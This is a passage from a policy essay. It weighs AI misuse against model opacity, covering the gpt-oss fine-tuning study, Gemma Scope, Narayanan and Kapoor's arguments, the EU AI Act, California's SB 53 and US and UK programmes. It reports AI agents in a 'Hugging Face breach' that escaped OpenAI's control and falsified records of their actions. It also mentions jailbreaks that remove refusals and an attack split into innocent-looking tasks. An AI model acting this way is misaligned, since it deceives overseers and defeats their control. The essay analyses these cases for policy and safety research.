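The study is a serious attempt to measure the right thing, and its method is more cautious than counting refusals. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

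The results could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. On the other hand, they did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than the tests showed. That makes the extra danger from gpt-oss look smaller, but it is not evidence that open models in general are safe.

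A deeper problem with comparing a model to its rivals is that the result can become more reassuring without the model becoming any safer. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. While the work was under way, two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and gpt-oss no longer stood out when compared with them.

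Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 40. If each new release scores four points more than the last, the fifth will reach 60, even though every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's total danger as well as what it adds. They also thought it possible that even small open models would reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

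### What researchers get from open models

Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its main commercial product. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the interpretability tools that the company released in December 2025 for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They include sparse autoencoders, which have had a mixed record so far, and transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation using units that are easier to interpret. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another.

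Outsiders could hardly have built these tools themselves. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make them. They have over a trillion parameters in total, partly because DeepMind made several versions for each layer. Anyone can now use them to study why a chatbot refuses a request, how a jailbreak gets past the refusal, or whether a model's written reasoning matches what it computes. Researchers had used the first Gemma Scope to study false statements by models and to identify secret information stored in a model.

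That helps people who worry about misuse as well as those who worry about opacity, although someone who learns how refusals work may also learn how to remove them. The larger doubt is how much the tools will reveal. DeepMind's interpretability team had by then made such research a lower priority, though it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it still hoped others would find the tools useful.

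DeepMind included the 27-billion-parameter model because some behaviour appears only in larger models, but larger models also tend to be more useful to criminals. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, had hoped for a model small enough to run on a phone, partly because a smaller one carries less risk of malicious use. Researchers who want to know whether the most advanced systems hide their faults would therefore learn most from the models that are riskiest to publish.

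### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending the targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that withholding weights does much to prevent misuse. They discussed the question in a 2023 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, shortly after Meta announced its language model LLaMA. Meta had planned to share the weights only with researchers who applied, but someone leaked the model a week after the announcement.

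Many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that similar models had been available for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They suspected that writing the text had never been the hard part. A spammer, for instance, mainly needs to find the few people who will fall for the scam. They took no position on whether companies should publish weights, and said people should reconsider the risk if there were still no reports of misuse a few months later.

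By 2025 there were many reports of misuse, but the best-documented cases, including the espionage campaign, involved Claude, a closed model whose developer could watch what its users did. Nobody can similarly watch what people do with an open model on their own machines. A lack of reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that criminals don't use them, and the many reports about Claude don't show that closed models are more dangerous.

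*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives Narayanan and Kapoor's fuller argument, which depends less on how common misuse is. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to recognise harm. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. The attacker's software combines such innocent tasks into a crime, much as GTG-1002's software did a few months after the paper was published. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make "a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

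They would rely mainly on defences against the attack itself. They would use email filters, safer browsers and staff training against phishing, and controls on dangerous materials and checks on the people who order them against biological weapons. These defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

They call the opposite approach nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open weights. They think it would be nearly impossible to enforce because so many organisations already know how to build these models. It would also concentrate the market, so one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of products. If only a few companies had advanced models, only their employees would have the deep access that safety research needs. On this view, the conflict between the two priorities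 is small, since publishing weights helps research and withholding them does little to stop criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that wide access to models could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. They advise governments to encourage open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Readers who find it less speculative, perhaps because of the Hugging Face breach, will give more weight to this drawback of wide access.

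### The critics' replies

Narayanan and Kapoor answered one critic, the journalist Derek Thompson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but argues that its dangers emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this could justify the government stopping companies from releasing some products. This argument treats opacity as a reason to restrict access, but restricting access also makes independent research on opacity harder.

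They reply that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, and that governments would need ever harsher controls for any longer delay. They cite the United States' abandoned attempt to restrict encryption software, which would have weakened a technology that online banking now depends on. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the American government has been poor at funding the protections they recommend.

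In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, accepts much of their case about jobs but thinks AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but we can't tell from it whether an email filter or a ban on open weights would stop more fraud.

A harder objection is that people can tolerate much more failure in some defences at the target than in others. A bank can survive one phishing email in a thousand getting through, but a city might not survive one successful release of an engineered virus. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and the trial with 153 novices is evidence that this work is hard. But their answer requires checks on materials to be in place before the model exists, and a developer that has published the weights can no longer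 wait for those checks.

### How long a delay restriction buys

AISI has tried to measure how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

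| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the long attack falls outside that range, but AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also did little to optimise the open models' performance, so they may be closer to the frontier than they look. The open models were cheaper. One run at the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and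 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These figures apply only to cybersecurity, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI in general, based on other organisations' data. The figures also may not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and nobody can infer from older models how soon open ones will catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the newer open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

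A lag of a few months supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restriction cannot be the main defence, but restriction can still help. Suppose defenders get a new model on its first day and need nine months to repair the weaknesses it can find. If the developer publishes the weights at once, attackers have nine months of unrestricted use before the repairs are finished. If an equally capable open model appears only after five months, they have four. Criminals can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards, so the real benefit would be smaller.

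The benefit also depends on defenders using the time. If a hospital has no money to replace its old computers, five months will make little difference. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that without intervention the dangers of today's most advanced systems will eventually come from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with him on early access for defenders, since they accept that testing before release could give defenders more time.

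A company deciding whether to publish weights can use the same comparison. If its model is weaker than existing open models, keeping it private delays misuse very little, and researchers gain something from its release. That was roughly OpenAI's position with gpt-oss. If the model is well ahead of every open rival, publishing it would let attackers use its capabilities months sooner.

### Access without publication

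The alternative for the most advanced models is to let outsiders study them without releasing the weights publicly. Giving copies to approved researchers is a poor way to do this. Meta did so with LLaMA, and a single leak made the approval process pointless.

A safer arrangement would keep the weights on the developer's computers. Researchers would submit experiments and get back activations or the results of changing them, while the developer logged their activity and blocked attempts to copy the model. This would give more people some access to a dangerous system, so it would need good security. But the developer could end that access, which it cannot do once the weights are published.

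Existing outside reviews have been much more limited. The gpt-oss reviewers saw an early draft and some private details of the method, and could question the researchers for an hour. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was also brief, and did not include new experiments on the main model. In both cases the company under review set the terms. Supervised access would tell the public more if someone else chose the researchers, and if the company could stop them from publishing details that would help an attacker but not results that embarrassed it.

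Developers could also try to make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out harmful biological text and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without the same reduction. More thorough removal might work better, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

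Supervised access would probably reach dozens of research teams, whereas any student with enough computing power can work on Gemma. Researchers could use an open model to develop a tool for finding hidden faults, since mistakes there do little harm and anyone can check the work, and then test it under supervision on a closed one. This would also help settle whether findings from a 27-billion-parameter model apply to the much more capable systems that companies sell.

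## How governments have divided their attention

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights or let outsiders study it. Governments have begun to set rules for developers and fund research of their own. Their rules mostly concern misuse and other recognisable harms, while they have mostly treated opacity as a subject for research. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the American AI Action Plan do not require developers to understand how their models work. Some of these texts require other kinds of explanation, which are easy to mistake for an explanation of how a model works.

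### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Article 86 covers most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that judge applicants for credit, jobs or university places. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's part in the decision and the decision's main elements from the organisation that made it.

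Suppose a bank uses a model to help assess loan applications and turns a woman down. The bank could tell her that the model scored her application, that a loan officer accepted the score, and that two missed payments counted most against her. It could check the last point by running the application again without the missed payments, and would not need to know how the model computed the score.

A less careful bank that used a language model might ask the model to explain a decision and pass on the answer. That answer could be fluent and wrong, like Claude's claim that it had "carried the 1". Article 86 does not set out how the bank should check an explanation before giving it. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to an explanation, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation could lead the applicant to dispute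 the wrong thing.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, suggests that the right in Article 86 may have little practical effect. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides an equivalent right, and the EU's data protection law already does. In Müller's terms, Article 86 deals mainly with shallow opacity, where an organisation could give reasons but doesn't.

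The European Commission's *Article 13* concerns the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Its instructions must state how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail or become dangerous. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

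The instructions also have to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as predictable use outside the system's intended purpose. This includes careless use as well as criminal use.

The Act relies mostly on measured performance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, robust and consistent. They think this works for a credit-scoring model, because a regulator can compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, but less well for an AI agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because no single answer is correct. They also point out that many performance measures capture what a system produces and not how it got there. The Act's approach resembles London's advice to judge medical AI by its results and has the same weakness when a system does many different jobs.

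Organisations don't yet have to comply with Article 13. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the EU's product safety laws.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, under the pre-omnibus timetable. If that date still holds, people gained a right to explanations sixteen months before the makers of these systems have to make them easier to interpret. A bank might argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the later date.

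### One source of risk among 37

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. The strictest rules apply to the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce any "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could do serious harm across the EU), and protect the models from theft.

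A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a developer that follows the code is presumed to be obeying the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused, but the underlying duties bind all four companies. The Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

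The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

Gardhouse and colleagues classify every risk except loss of control as a risk of misuse, although the entry on weapons also covers accidents. They find that the Act itself contains fairly little about malicious use and that most of the detailed requirements come from the code.

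Opacity is not one of the four, but a separate appendix on what might give rise to a systemic risk lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". This is one of 37 items in the appendix (14 abilities, ten tendencies and 13 other sources). The others include a model's skill at hacking, its vulnerability to theft and the number of people who use it.

Placing opacity here is sensible because it avoids the expert survey's problem of rating a cause beside its own effects. But it also means developers have to do less about it. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the protections each level requires, but it does not have to define a level of ignorance at which it would stop.

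The code does require developers to allow for what they don't know. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case their tests have failed to bring out a model's full abilities. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers.

Testers should get access to the model's activations "as appropriate", and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach. The same terms apply to outside evaluators, whom the developer must use in most cases. If the developer searches and cannot find qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them after taking the extra uncertainty into account.

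The most important provision for interpretability may be the requirement that signatories use evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", although it doesn't mention interpretability. If researchers built an interpretability tool that reliably found hidden faults that other tests missed, a signatory that ignored it would find it hard to argue that its testing met this standard, even if the code's wording had not changed.

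That depends on officials knowing the state of the art. The code's chairs, who led the drafting, warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted the Commission to create a team for this and to enlarge the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that even extensive assessments can fully overcome the opacity of AI agents. They are also pessimistic about detecting misuse in advance, because attackers can split a crime into parts, as GTG-1002 did. The code's main method, careful testing before release, can therefore fail against both dangers.

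### California's definition of a catastrophe

California treated misuse and loss of control more equally in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

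The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could foreseeably lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

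A model helping someone develop weapons is usually classed as misuse, and a model evading human control is classed as loss of control. A cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised could be either, depending on whether someone launched it on purpose.

The espionage campaign that used Claude might fall outside this definition even if it had done far more damage, because its human operators made several important decisions in each intrusion, which a court could regard as meaningful oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the definition better, since they carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded OpenAI's control. But they caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the law would treat a similar escape as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably cause that much.

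Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds count only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has led to harm. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer doesn't have to report this if it happened in a test designed to bring out such deception. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified records of their actions, so OpenAI might have had to report the deception. Lawyers could argue about whether it made a catastrophe more likely, and whether a test of hacking was also a test of deception.

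The definition of catastrophic risk also takes account of uplift. It excludes information from a model if people can already get much the same information from a public source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the definition by pointing out that rival open models are just as dangerous, a comparison OpenAI relied on when it released gpt-oss.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify dangerous abilities and protect against them. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The framework must cover the risk that a model will get around human oversight, but the law does not require the framework to describe how the model works.

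An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law is much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Enforcement depends on someone finding out that a company has broken its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that this was especially embarrassing given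 "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, but it later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which shows that it is willing to take the company to court.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own published rules. An outsider can check that by comparing the rules with what the company did. SB 53 can therefore reduce secrecy, and it may help prevent some misuse, but it does little about opacity.

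### Washington's case for interpretability

The American government has made the clearest official statement that opacity is a problem. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a section on interpretability, control and robustness. According to Breaking Defense, the plan says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake.

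This concern is closer to Wood and Rebera's autonomous weapon example than to Amodei's fear of hidden deception. An army needs to know when a system will fail, even if the system has no hidden aims and nobody is misusing it.

The plan does not require AI companies to explain their models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan applies mainly to the government itself. Besides interpretability, the plan prioritizes evaluating AI for threats to national security and protecting the country against biological attack. It also proposes requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend checks of this kind.

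Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. DARPA (2026), a document from June, describes the resulting programme, AI Forge. It covers all three subjects and concentrates on basic research that national security requires and companies are not already doing. DARPA hopes to reduce the risks of such research enough that the leading AI companies will invest in it too.

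The plan's call for interpretability research led to a programme about eleven months later. That doesn't show how high a priority interpretability is, because the programme also covers adversarial robustness and control. Research on adversarial robustness aims to make models hold up when somebody tries to trick them, which would help against jailbreaks and so against misuse. Research on control aims to keep a system within limits even when its developers don't fully trust it. DARPA can therefore support both camps, although its managers will have to set priorities when they divide the money.

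### The British institute's new name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute and the Home Office set up a joint team on criminal misuse.

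This appeared to be a victory for people who put misuse first, but the institute kept studying loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers without permission. In July it announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend.

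The new projects make it unlikely that the institute abandoned the subject, but they don't show how it divided its staff. The share of its work devoted to loss of control could have fallen even if the amount grew. The change of name is weak evidence of whether its priorities changed. The American centre helping DARPA with interpretability was also called an AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

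The chairs of the EU code pointed out that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. They still held it up as a model because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and recruiting faster. An institute like this can study questions that are too unsettled for a law, but it cannot force a company to cooperate.

### Why legislators don't require understanding

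An organisation can satisfy each of the European and Californian texts without explaining a model's internal workings.

| Text | What it requires | How someone could comply without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | Describe the AI's role and test which facts changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Help users interpret a system's output | Report its measured accuracy and known failures |
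| EU code of practice | Keep four main risks at an acceptable level | Test the model's behaviour and allow for what the tests missed |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Describe its tests and protections honestly |

The simplest reason is that nobody could obey a stronger rule. A law banning any model its developer couldn't explain would today ban every large language model, so legislators who want businesses and hospitals to keep using these models could not vote for it.

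A weaker rule might require developers to explain as much as they can. But this could produce a lot of paperwork, a concern that was part of Amodei's case against compulsory tests. A company could submit thousands of labelled features, and officials would have no reliable way to tell whether the labels were right. The EU code's signatories acknowledge that finding the best ways to understand models and make them safe "remains an evolving challenge".

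Legislators sometimes require things that industry can't yet do. In 1970 the US Congress ordered car makers to cut several pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, though they had no proven way to do it. The companies won extensions, but the threat of the law helped bring about the development of catalytic converters, which most new American cars had by 1975.

That worked partly because an inspector can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe. There is no agreed measure of how well a developer understands a model. Misuse is easier to write into law because lawmakers can borrow from existing laws. SB 53 refers to murder, assault, extortion and theft, terms that courts have interpreted for centuries. The greater number of rules about misuse is therefore only weak evidence that governments consider it the more serious danger.

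A regulator that lacks a measure could instead test whether developers can find faults. It could train models with hidden faults, as AuditBench did, and require each developer's auditors to look for them. The regulator would have to keep changing the faults, or companies would prepare for the ones they knew about. It would also have to start with a low pass mark, or only require companies to publish their scores, since even the best method on AuditBench often failed. Developers could use any method, so they would have a reason to pay for interpretability research if it helped them find more faults than cheaper methods.
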